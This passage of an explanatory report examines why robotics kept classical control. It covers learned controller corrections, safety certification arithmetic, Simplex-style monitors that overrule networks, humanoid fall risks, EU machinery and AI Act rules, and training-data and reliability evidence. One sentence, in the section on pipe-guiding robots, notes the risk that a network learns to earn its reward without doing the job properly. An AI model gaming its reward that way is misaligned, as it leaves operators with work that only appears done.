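The researchers deliberately gave the PI controller an inaccurate model of the arm, and part of the improvement came from correcting for this. With an accurate model, the PI controller's error was about 1.0 millimetre, still at least twice that of the version with the network. The comparison also has one of the biases that *Leveling the Playing Field* describes, because the PI constants came from a standard design rule, while training rewarded the network directly for reducing the tracking error. To address this, Nobar and colleagues calculated a minimum error for PI controllers with the same inaccurate model and constants up to twice as large, and the network's error was lower.

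The robot also relied on a classical method, the Kalman filter, to correct for delay. In the simulations, camera measurements were 70 to 150 milliseconds old, and at the middle belt speed the object travels 2.4 to 5.2 millimetres in that time. The filter, a standard way to estimate position from noisy measurements, used the belt's speed to calculate the object's current position. This correction is several times larger than the network's. The errors in the table are distances from the filter's estimate, so they don't include any error in the estimate itself.

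Friction is another target for learning because it is hard to describe with equations. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, controlled a six-joint arm with MPC at 50 Hz. A classical program called a disturbance observer compared the arm's expected and actual motion and cancelled slow disturbances, up to about 1.8 Hz. A network estimated what the observer missed, including friction. The network reduced the arm's tracking error by 27.8% on the real robot, and by 38.0% when the base was shaking, which had not happened in training.

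Kim and colleagues also limited the network's correction so that the arm would stay within a known error even if the network's output was completely wrong. A strict calculation allowed a correction of about 0.04 newton metres in a typical case, far too little to cancel disturbances of a newton metre or more. They therefore raised the limit to 3 newton metres. By their formula, this widens the guaranteed error region about 16-fold, from 0.05 to 0.79 in a combined measure of joint angles and speeds. The guarantee may keep the arm from running out of control, but it is too loose to ensure precision, and it depends on constants estimated in simulation.

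They name two main obstacles to using reinforcement learning on industrial arms, neither of which concerns computing time: the sim-to-real gap and the amount of data and resources needed to train on real robots.

Learned corrections can also cause problems. *Predict the Swing, Match the Speed* (2026) describes a robot that guides swinging pipes into place, using learned vision to locate them and a learned correction to a conventional controller. The paper lists two known risks of such corrections: abrupt changes can make the hardware vibrate, and a network may learn to earn its reward without doing the job properly.

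A more cautious approach is to use learning to choose a classical controller's settings. *Optimizing Operation Recipes* applies reinforcement learning to the recipes that chemical plants follow, including the target values and constants of their PID controllers. The PID loops still issue the commands, so the learned part doesn't have to run as fast as they do, and an operator can read the settings it chooses.

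### Why each case stayed classical

Classical control still dominates in three of the cases mainly because learning offers little benefit, and in the other two mainly because safety must be proven. Timing contributes in some of the cases but is not the main reason in any.

| Machine | Main reason | Role of timing |
|---|---|---|
| Servo drives | little benefit | larger networks would need faster chips |
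| Machine tools | little benefit | the axes need microsecond coordination, which existing drives provide |
| Repetitive arms | little benefit | closed interfaces restrict any outside controller |
| Surgical robots | proof of safety, for robots that choose their own movements | minor |
| Airliners | proof of safety | minor |

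## What safety certification asks of a learned controller

An industrial robot arm can kill someone who stands in its way, so a factory puts it behind a fence with a switch on the gate that stops the motors when the gate opens. The switch, its wiring and the electronics that cut the power perform a safety function, and they have to work even when the rest of the robot has failed. The factory therefore doesn't need proof that the arm's controller will never make a mistake.

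Part of the timing argument's third premise is that nobody can show that learned models are safe. How much that matters depends on the model's job. A network that chooses grips inside the fence can be wrong every hour without hurting anyone, but a single mistake can be fatal if a network replaces the switch on the gate.

### Limits on dangerous failures

Functional safety is the engineering discipline of showing that a safety function will work when needed. Engineers express the result as a rate of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves people unprotected, so a sensor fault that stops the robot unnecessarily doesn't count.

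ISO 13849, a machinery standard, grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Machinery standards don't use SIL 4.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL | Failure-free hours needed to show it by testing | Time for a fleet running 2,000 hours a week |
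|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 30,000 | 15 weeks |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 300,000 | 3 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 million | 10 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 3 million | 29 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 30 million | 290 years |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, made PL d the default for a robot's safety functions. A machine that just meets PL d would average 114 years of nonstop operation between dangerous failures. The 2025 edition sets requirements function by function and includes the rules for robots that work beside people, previously a separate document.

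### What testing alone can show

The last two columns of the table come from a short calculation. Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a steady rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in N hours is

e^(−λN)

If a controller fails dangerously at a constant rate of 3/N per hour, it has about a 5% chance of running for N hours without a dangerous failure. A test of N hours without such a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/N per hour. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour with the same confidence takes about 3 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure.

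Boston Dynamics' test fleet of Spots walks about 2,000 hours a week. At that rate, the test would take 29 years. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours, or 45 years. After one year without a failure, engineers could claim a failure rate below about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which meets only PL a. They would also have to start again whenever they retrained the network, unless they could show that the new version was no worse.

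A larger fleet would shorten the wait. If each of the 1,500 customer-owned Spots walked 20 hours a week, together they would accumulate 3 million hours in under two years, but the people around them would be exposed to the controller before its safety had been established. Simulation is faster still, though it can reveal only the failures that the simulator reproduces.

The limit is even harder to meet for a function that has to recognise danger. Suppose people walk up to a robot ten times an hour and a learned camera system has to detect them. To stay below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, it can miss at most one approach in 10 million. A network that missed one in 10,000 would be impressive in most uses of image recognition, but it would exceed the limit by a factor of 1,000.

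### How engineers certify conventional systems

Nobody tests an emergency stop for 29 years either. For hardware, engineers start from the known failure rates of relays, sensors and other parts, and calculate the rate for the whole system. They also use redundancy. Suppose a stop circuit has two channels, each of which fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a daily self-test finds any failed channel. The rate at which both fail between tests is

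(10⁻⁵)² × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

In practice some causes, such as heat or a power surge, disable both channels at once. If 2% of failures happen this way, they add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is far more than the first figure, but the total still meets PL d.

Redundancy helps much less with neural networks. Two copies of a network make the same mistake on the same image, so they share almost all their failures. Networks with different training data or different sensors share fewer, but both may still miss a person crouching in dark clothing.

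Because software doesn't wear out, the standards prescribe how to develop it rather than assign it a failure rate. Developers write down what the program must do, link each requirement to a piece of code, then review and test every piece. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI among the techniques for correcting faults and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

A trained network doesn't fit this process. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "semantic gap", meaning that no specification sets out which output should follow from which input. Developers train a network to recognize people because nobody can write an exact rule for which patterns of pixels are a person. A reviewer also can't point to the weights that meet a particular requirement.

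Locherer and colleagues propose an assurance argument instead. The developer starts with the claim that the system is acceptably safe and divides it into narrower claims until a test or measurement can settle each one. Some of the evidence comes from machines in use. For example, if a detector misses the same person in five images in a row, one of the claims has failed and the developer must find out why. The machine needs a second sensor to discover the miss. The researchers also report that the bodies that assess safety systems lack the kind of concrete, accepted procedure for judging AI that they have for ordinary software. Two of the researchers work for ifm electronic, which makes industrial sensors and would benefit from such a procedure.

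The international standards are at a similar stage. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI by how far existing safety standards can cover it and by how closely it is involved in a safety function. That involvement ranges from a network that makes the safety decision itself to one separated well enough that it cannot affect the safety function. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements. A draft specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them.

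Better timing would not solve this problem. Engineers have proved that a small network on Patmos, a processor designed for timing analysis, always finishes within 83 milliseconds. That satisfies a hard deadline, but an assessor would still have to check whether the network's output was correct.

### How response time becomes distance

Timing does affect certification through distance. If a sensor detects someone walking towards a robot, the robot has to stop before they reach it. Safety engineers calculate the minimum distance between the edge of the detection zone and the hazard as

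S = K·T + C

K is the person's approach speed, normally 1.6 metres a second for walking. T is the total time from detection until the robot stops moving, and C allows for how far someone can reach into the zone before the sensor responds.

Suppose a laser scanner responds in 100 milliseconds, the robot takes another 300 to stop, and C is 850 millimetres, about the length of a human arm. The scanner's zone must begin 1,490 millimetres from the robot. Every extra 100 milliseconds of response time adds 160 millimetres. If the robot can move towards the person at 1 metre a second while it is reacting, that adds another 100 millimetres.

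T has to cover the slowest response, so jitter also increases the space needed. One of the image networks that Sinha and colleagues tested had a median time of 0.83 milliseconds but a worst case of 99 milliseconds. A designer would have to allow 158 millimetres for the worst case, compared with about 1 millimetre for the median.

For most factories, an extra 16 centimetres adds expense but does not rule out the robot. The formula also counts only the delays of the safety function. If a scanner and a safety circuit can stop the arm by themselves, the network that plans the arm's movements can take a second per action without increasing T.

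### Letting a simple monitor overrule the network

Most robots that work near people and have learned controllers therefore rely on a certified conventional monitor. The learned controller runs the robot while the monitor checks a few measurements, such as speed, position and the distance to the nearest person. If a measurement approaches its limit, the monitor stops the robot or hands control to a simpler controller.

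Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a general form of this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The switch must act while the simple controller can still bring the machine to safety. Aviation engineers call the same approach run-time assurance.

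For an arm, the simple controller can just apply the brakes. Suppose the arm is moving at 1 metre a second towards a boundary it must not cross. The monitor checks it every 10 milliseconds, and the brakes can slow it by 5 metres a second every second. In the worst case, the network accelerates the arm at the same rate until the next check. By then the arm has travelled 10 millimetres and reached 1.05 metres a second, and it needs another 110 millimetres to stop. So the monitor has to act when about 120 millimetres remain, plus an allowance for the brakes to engage.

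This calculation takes a few multiplications and requires no knowledge of the network. Even if the network misses its deadline or outputs nonsense, the arm will still stop in time. The hard real-time requirement now applies to the monitor, which is simple enough to analyse with conventional methods.

Safety-rated speed and separation monitoring works the same way. A certified sensor measures how far away people are, and the robot slows down as they approach and stops if they come too close. Many industrial arms have the necessary safety electronics, separate from the computer that plans their movements. A company that replaces the planning software with a neural network can often keep the same safety system.

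A monitor can only protect people from hazards that it measures. One that measures speed and distance can't detect that the gripper is holding a knife, or that the cup it is about to hand over contains boiling water. Frequent stops also make a robot less useful. The stopping distance has to allow for the worst the network could do, so the robot must stop just as far from people even if the network has learned to move carefully around them.

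### Robots that fall when the power goes

When a robot arm loses power, its brakes hold the joints in place, but a standing humanoid that loses power falls over. If it topples like a rigid pole from a lean of 5 degrees, with its weight centred 1 metre above the floor, it hits the ground after about 1.2 seconds. A 60-kilogram robot releases almost 600 joules in such a fall, about as much as a 20-kilogram sack dropped from 3 metres.

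An emergency stop that cuts the power can therefore cause the injury it is supposed to prevent. A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone up to 1.7 metres from its feet when it falls, and a person walking towards it could cover 1.9 metres during the fall. To avoid hitting them, the robot would have to cut its power while they were still about 3.6 metres away, which is too far for a machine designed to work among people.

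The simple controller in a Simplex arrangement would have to keep the robot balanced, or at least lower it gently to the floor. The balance sensors, computer, leg motors and battery would therefore all be part of the safety function. The main difficulty would be showing that the robot stays up on a wet floor, with a failed joint or after a shove, with perhaps one dangerous failure in a million hours. Speed is less of a problem, since a body of this height can tolerate a delay of well over a tenth of a second. No controller can keep a robot upright after a hard enough shove, so any proof must include limits on what may happen to the robot. These requirements apply to a classical balance controller as much as to a learned one.

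Manufacturers can avoid the problem in several ways. The robot can crouch or sit before it cuts its own power, although it still needs working control for the second or two that this takes. It can have a wheeled base that stands by itself. Or it can work behind a barrier, as an ordinary arm does. Four-legged robots such as Spot pose less of a problem because they are low and light, so a fall does less harm.

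No international standard for these robots is finished yet. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which national standards bodies comment on the text. It covers legged robots and balancing wheeled ones in workplaces that restrict or exclude the public. It leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator entirely controls, as well as the hazards of explosive atmospheres, where ANYmal X is meant to work. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular uses.

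Humanoid sales are running ahead of the standard. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a Counterpoint Research forecast that more than 50,000 humanoids will ship in 2026, about seven times the IFR's count for 2025, although the two may define humanoids differently. The Italian company Generative Bionics is giving its humanoid a safety control system independent of its AI, along with a skin that senses touch and nearby objects. The company plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027 and a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030.

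### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Status | What it means for learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | published | sets requirements for an industrial robot's safety functions, whatever method moves the robot |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | published in 2024 | guidance on AI in safety functions |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | draft | would turn guidance into requirements |
| ISO 25785-1 | draft | would cover balancing robots in workplaces |
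| EU Machinery Regulation | applies from 20 January 2027 | an outside body must assess "self-evolving" safety systems |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk AI | no longer apply directly to machinery | the EU must add matching rules to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |

Standards are voluntary, but under European law, if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially listed, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

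The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Most manufacturers can still assess their own machines, but for a short list of products they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has approved. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in.

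According to Locherer and colleagues, the manufacturer can choose to have the notified body examine a sample of the product, assess the company's whole quality system, or inspect each unit. For a machine with a built-in learned safety system, the notified body has to assess only that system, not the rest of the robot.

The Regulation also requires self-evolving control systems to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and to let people correct it at all times. Software that makes safety decisions must record data about those decisions, and the manufacturer must arrange for the data to be kept for a year in case a national authority asks for it. A monitor can easily keep an arm within a defined space, but keeping a robot with a VLA to a defined task is harder, since customers buy it to give it new instructions.

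Some of the Regulation's general rules look almost impossible for a humanoid to meet. Machines must be stable enough not to fall over, and losing power must not create a hazard. But if the state of the art doesn't let a manufacturer fully meet a requirement, the Regulation allows a design that comes as close as possible. It also allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements, which could include crouching.

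Practical guidance on the Regulation is late. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) show that in April officials were still drafting a non-binding guide, with a subgroup on AI. A review of about 670 existing machinery standards was nearly complete, and the Commission plans to add restrictions to them where necessary, particularly for new requirements such as those on AI. The minutes also record concerns that existing standards only partly cover the Regulation's requirements, especially on cybersecurity and AI.

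### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

Developers of nearly all the learned controllers in this account train the network and fix its weights before shipping it. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and lawyers and engineers disagree about whether the term includes a network with fixed weights.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, describes a narrow and a broad reading of "self-evolving". The narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning in use. The broad reading, which Intertek favours, also covers frozen networks, because their behaviour came from training and remains hard to predict in new situations. The Danish Technological Institute, a notified body, also adopts the broad reading in *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*. Its working definition includes software that finished training before the machine was switched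 on. Both organisations sell assessments, so the broad reading brings them customers, but a notified body's view also matters in practice because manufacturers need its certificate.

The Regulation's wording partly supports each side. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after sale, which sounds like learning in use. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats self-evolving behaviour and machine learning as separate properties. The legislators would have had little need for both terms if every trained network were self-evolving.

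However, the Regulation forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. A safety system that kept learning in use would have great difficulty complying. The narrow reading would therefore apply the special assessment to products that hardly anyone could sell and exempt the frozen networks that companies want to sell. The broad reading makes more practical sense, though only a court can settle the question.

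For now, a company with a frozen person-detecting network would need a notified body on either reading. Devices that detect people, and electronic units that perform safety functions, are on a second list in the Regulation. Their manufacturers can do without a notified body only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and no harmonised machinery standard yet covers AI in this way.

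### Machinery leaves the AI Act's high-risk rules

Until 2026, a learned safety component for a machine was due to fall under two EU laws, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The AI Act classes AI in the safety components of many products as high-risk and sets requirements for training data, risk management, documentation and human oversight.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, changed this. It moved machinery to the part of the AI Act whose products are exempt from most of the high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety rules in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should then need only one assessment, though much will depend on what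 the Commission writes.

Industry had asked for the change. *AI omnibus* (2026), from the technology lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, puts the saving for a typical small or medium-sized firm at €600,000 at most in the first year. During the negotiations, VDMA, the association of German machine builders, supported moving machinery out but warned that a halfway solution might create even more confusion.

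Trade unions opposed it. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and doesn't brake, leaving no record of why. They argue that workers' protections are unsettled until 2028.

Their timing argument is weaker than it looks. The AI Act's high-risk rules for products had not yet begun to apply, and the same law postponed them to 2 August 2028 for the products that stay under the AI Act. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its version of the rules no later than those products do, but if the Commission is late, there will be a gap. The Machinery Regulation will also require some records of safety decisions from January 2027, at least for self-evolving systems. But manufacturers have to keep those records only for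 national authorities, so the forklift driver in the example could not demand to see them.

Until machinery has its own standards, manufacturers may rely on those for the AI Act, but these are also late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. By then, the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

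### Do the rules hold learning back?

Certification clearly makes learned components harder to use in safety functions. A company that makes conventional light curtains can follow a harmonised standard and approve its own product. A company that makes a learned camera system for the same job has to pay a notified body to assess it, and neither of them has an accepted method for the assessment. The camera might tell a person from a pallet where a laser scanner stops for both, but the scanner is much easier to certify. This has probably slowed the use of learned vision in safety systems, although it spread quickly in the rest of robotics.

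The rules do much less to explain why robotics was slow to adopt learned motion control. If a certified monitor can stop the arm, the network that moves it has no safety function. The 2026 law makes a similar distinction for the AI Act. An AI system used only for tasks such as automation or improving performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. A factory could replace the motion planners of all its fenced robots with neural networks without submitting any of them to a notified body for assessment.

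The specific European rules on learned safety systems take effect in 2027 and 2028, so they can't have delayed products in the 2010s, although companies may have held back in recent years in anticipation. Older standards did apply that decade, but mostly to the same narrow set of safety functions. Research had even more freedom. The Machinery Regulation exempts machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories, and allows companies to demonstrate noncompliant machines at trade fairs if they display a sign and protect the audience.

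A comparison with the United States also suggests that European law was not the main obstacle. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specifically for industrial robots, and companies don't need government approval to sell one. If European law had been the main obstacle, American manufacturers should have been well ahead. But of the two companies known to have sold robots with learned walking, one is American and the other is Swiss. The Swiss company, whose customers include a Finnish steelmaker, may have been first. Two companies are a small sample, and American buyers often insist on the international standards anyway.

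Humanoids that work among people are the exception, because their ordinary control can't be separated from safety. If a humanoid's balance network fails, the robot may fall on someone. Under the AI Act's new wording, that danger is enough to make the network a safety component, even if the company intended it only as a walking controller. The Machinery Regulation requires assessment by a notified body only for learned systems that ensure safety functions, and its text leaves open whether staying upright is one. The Commission could settle this in the requirements it has to write by August 2028. Several companies hope to be selling these robots in large numbers by then.

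## Other explanations: data, contact, reliability and cost

The fourth premise of the timing argument is that only deadlines explain why robotics adopted learning late. Roboticists usually give other reasons: a shortage of training data, the physics of contact, the reliability customers expect, and cost. These reasons overlap, since robot data are scarce partly because robots are expensive. But they don't all imply that the same machines would adopt learning first, so driverless cars and walking robots help to separate them.

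### Data

Neural networks learn from examples. The web was full of text and photographs long before anyone trained a large model on them, but almost nobody had recorded a robot's joint movements during tasks such as folding a towel. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, notes that no comparable public stock of good robot data exists, so developers have to make their own. One of the most common methods is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while its images and joint movements are recorded. Each hour of data takes an hour of both the robot's and the operator's time. The operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate tasks difficult to do well, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings end up being useful.

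Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset from teleoperated robots reported by 2025 contained about one year of data.

Goldberg's figure comes from converting words and images into the time a person needs to take them in. Text alone gives a similar result. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 89,000 years to read them.

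Companies had collected the one-year dataset in a little under a year. At that rate, Goldberg writes, it would take 100,000 years to give a robot as much training data as ChatGPT. Goldberg uses the forecast to argue that companies should collect data faster by combining learning with conventional engineering, selling robots that already do one job well, and recording what those robots do at work.

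Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, did this with parcel-sorting machines and gathered 22 years of robot data in four years. That is over twenty times the size of the dataset in the 100,000-to-one comparison, but it covers a narrow range of work. Factories could have saved far more data from their welding and painting arms but mostly didn't, partly because a network learns very little from a million recordings of the same weld.

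Researchers debated the question at a large robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) sets out the arguments, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises them. Daniela Rus of MIT argued that physical models work in controlled settings but fail outside them, and that none covers a job like folding laundry. Russ Tedrake, also at MIT, described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As demonstrations accumulated across several tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand.

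On the other side, Aude Billard argued that real data are scarce, simulations limited and tasks endlessly variable, so adding more data alone risks producing brittle systems. Frank Park thought physics could help researchers decide which data to collect. Animesh Garg favoured a mixture, because robots trained only on raw data had struggled with unusual cases that a physical model could have predicted. They disagreed mostly about how much data a robot needs if engineers also give it some physics. If Billard and Park are right, the robot needs much less than 100,000 years of data, and the size of the gap is a poor guide to how long robotics will take.

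The gap has also narrowed quickly. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* declared in November 2025 that robotics was no longer limited by data. Dyna Robotics has since trained a model on a larger collection, and *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026) describes one of similar size at NVIDIA. The table converts each collection into years of nonstop viewing or reading.

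| Collection | Size | Nonstop time |
|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated dataset in Goldberg's comparison, 2025 | not stated | about 1 year |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 hours | 31 years |
| Generalist, April 2026 | over 500,000 hours | 57 years |
| Dyna Robotics, 2026 | over 1 million hours | 114 years |
| NVIDIA, November 2026 | 1 million hours, a tenth of them public | 114 years |
| Text for the language model GPT-3, 2020 | 300 billion tokens | 1,800 years |
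| Text and images for a large model, 2025 | not stated | 100,000 years |

Figure is collecting data even faster. Its *Introducing Index* describes a phone app through which more than 44,000 people a week contribute recordings. The app takes in 30 minutes of video every second, or 1,800 years a year. At that rate, Figure would reach 100,000 years of video in about 56 years.

These are mostly recordings of people, though, and Goldberg was counting video paired with a robot's motion commands. O'Shei notes that a video of a hand shows what the person is trying to do, but not the joint torques, the sense of touch or the limits of a particular robot's wrist. NVIDIA's collection includes hand and head tracking, which makes it easier to translate the movement to a robot. The gap has hardly closed by Goldberg's strict definition, but the companies are betting that robots can also learn from recordings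 that fall outside it.

Their results partly support the bet. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, an analysis of Dyna's model, reports the model's scores on 14 tasks after some further training on robots. The model scored 20% with 1,000 hours of human video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. The analysis also reports that the model never turned a key in a lockbox with 100,000 hours of video or less, but did so 90% of the time with a million.

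The average gain was 11 points per tenfold increase. If that continued, a score of 99% would require over 10 billion hours of video, or more than a million years. Extrapolating in a straight line is crude, as the lockbox result shows, but it suggests that video of people alone won't produce a dependable robot.

Generalist greatly reduced the data needed for each new task. Its GEN-1 model learned first from people wearing recording devices, then from about one hour of robot data per task. It succeeded 99% of the time at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. The company's previous model averaged 64% on these tasks, and a version of it trained without the human recordings averaged 19%. The recordings account for the rise from 19% to 64%, but the further rise to 99% had several causes, including a better training method and reinforcement learning.

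The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. Physical Intelligence trained versions of its π0.5 model with parts of the data removed. Removing recordings from robot arms placed in many other homes reduced success on familiar kinds of object from 83% to 57%. Removing web data barely changed that success rate, but it reduced how often the robot followed instructions about unfamiliar objects from 94% to 80%.

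Lichtenberg (2026), in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, reports that the founders of Dexory, which makes warehouse robots, think AI for physical machines is far behind AI for text because there isn't enough data. This explanation fits perception well, since networks for robot vision could start from web photographs, but it fits walking badly because legged robots learned to walk mainly in simulation, without a large collection of recordings from real robots.

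### Contact

Simulators reproduce a hand picking up a cup less well than a foot on the ground, which limits how much robots can practise handling objects cheaply in simulation. Goldberg explains that the edges and surfaces in contact keep changing, materials deform slightly, and friction depends on microscopic details of the surface. All of these are hard to measure, and small errors in any of them can decide whether the robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

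Friction is the easiest to work out. Two fingers pressing on opposite sides of a glass can hold it if

N ≥ W/(2μ)

where N is the force of each finger, W is the weight and μ is the coefficient of friction. A glass of water weighing 4 newtons (about 400 grams) needs a grip of 4 newtons per finger if μ is 0.5. If the glass is wet and μ is only 0.25, it needs 8. A network that learned in a simulator with too much friction will drop it. Engineers can vary the friction during training so that the network learns to grip harder, but the harder grip may crush a paper cup.

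A walking robot has more room for error. Its foot stays put as long as the sideways push is less than μ times the downward push. In steady walking, the sideways push might be a fifth of the downward one, so the foot holds whether μ is 0.4 or 0.6. The simulator's value for μ can therefore be wrong by a third without changing the outcome. A flying drone has even less trouble because it doesn't touch anything.

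Position errors cause similar trouble. Fast simulators usually treat objects as rigid, let them overlap slightly and calculate the force from the overlap. If the fingers and glass have a combined stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre, an error of 0.2 millimetres changes the force by 10 newtons, more than twice the grip the dry glass needed. On a larger scale, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) points out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass.

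Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones. A mug's position and orientation can be described with six numbers, but a towel simulated as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500, three for each point. The simulator also has to compute where the towel touches itself.

There are exceptions. In 2019, the same year as ETH Zurich's learned walking controller, OpenAI trained a network entirely in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube in a robot hand. OpenAI varied friction, size and many other properties in the simulation so widely that the network also worked on the real hand, although it solved only about a fifth of the hardest scrambles. More recently, Skild AI trained a model on huge numbers of simulations of many kinds of robot. Rivière and Denain describe its robot putting earphones into their charging case and repositioning them when they sat badly. The robot took at least three times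 as long as a person, and the company showed the task only with those earphones and that case.

Engineers can also avoid much of the problem by choosing suitable hardware. A suction cup holds a parcel without careful control of finger forces. But contact makes classical control difficult too, which is the best reply to the contact explanation. An engineer who writes equations for grasping a wet glass needs the same coefficient of friction that the simulator gets wrong. Contact therefore better explains why robots of any kind rarely handle varied objects than why they kept classical control. Rivière and Denain find that every leading company now uses a large pretrained network for the hardest handling tasks.

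### Reliability

Customers buy a robot to do a job thousands of times. For years, learned systems succeeded often enough for a research paper or a video but not for a factory. A small difference in the success rate greatly changes how many staff a robot needs. The table assumes a robot makes 600 picks an hour and a person spends one minute on each failure.

| Success per pick | Failures per hour | Average time between failures | Staff time per robot |
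|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 2 minutes | 30 minutes an hour |
| 99% | 6 | 10 minutes | 6 minutes an hour |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 36 seconds an hour |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 4 seconds an hour |

At 99% reliability, one person can look after at most ten robots, and fewer in practice because some failures happen at the same time. At 99.9%, the limit is 100. The chance that a robot works for an hour without failing is 0.2% at 99% reliability and 55% at 99.9%.

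The more actions a task takes, the more reliable each one has to be. Figure's dishwasher demonstration took 61 actions in a row. If each action succeeded 99% of the time and the robot could not correct a mistake, it would finish the job in 54% of attempts. At 99.9% per action, it would finish in 94% of attempts.

Ambi's parcel sorters show that customers will accept frequent failures. Goldberg writes that the machines drop a parcel a few times an hour and that people help when this happens. The machines had sorted over 100 million parcels in 22 years of combined operation, or about 520 an hour. Three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4%. Dropping a parcel usually does little damage, and someone can pick it up later.

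Other results from paid work are similar. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that warehouse picking is more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. An earlier Dyna model folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them met the quality standard. Someone can refold each of the roughly 2,000 others in seconds. The battery maker CATL's humanoid robots also succeed 99% of the time at plugging connectors into battery packs. Failures are a bigger problem there, because a pack with 20 connectors would have at least one faulty connection 18% of the time unless the robot or a later inspection caught it.

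Long runs without failure can give stronger evidence than percentages. GEN-1 packed blocks over 1,800 times in a row and folded boxes over 200 times. By the calculation used for safety tests, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.17% for blocks and 1.5% for boxes, provided that Generalist didn't pick its best run from several.

Homes are much harder. In September 2026, Figure tested a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes near San Francisco that its robots had never entered. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

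To pass a tidying trial, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, with no partial credit, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. A trial also failed if a person had to step in for safety. If tidying succeeded at the average rate of 56%, and each toy in a room of 14 were an independent attempt, the robot would have handled about 96% of toys correctly.

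Figure then repeated the trials with a network that had the same design and the same training on the three tasks, but had not first been trained on Index, the company's recordings of people. It succeeded 9% of the time, which by the same calculation corresponds to 84% of toys. Both networks ran on the same kind of robot and faced the same deadlines, so the difference in success came from data. This is the most direct evidence against the fourth premise.

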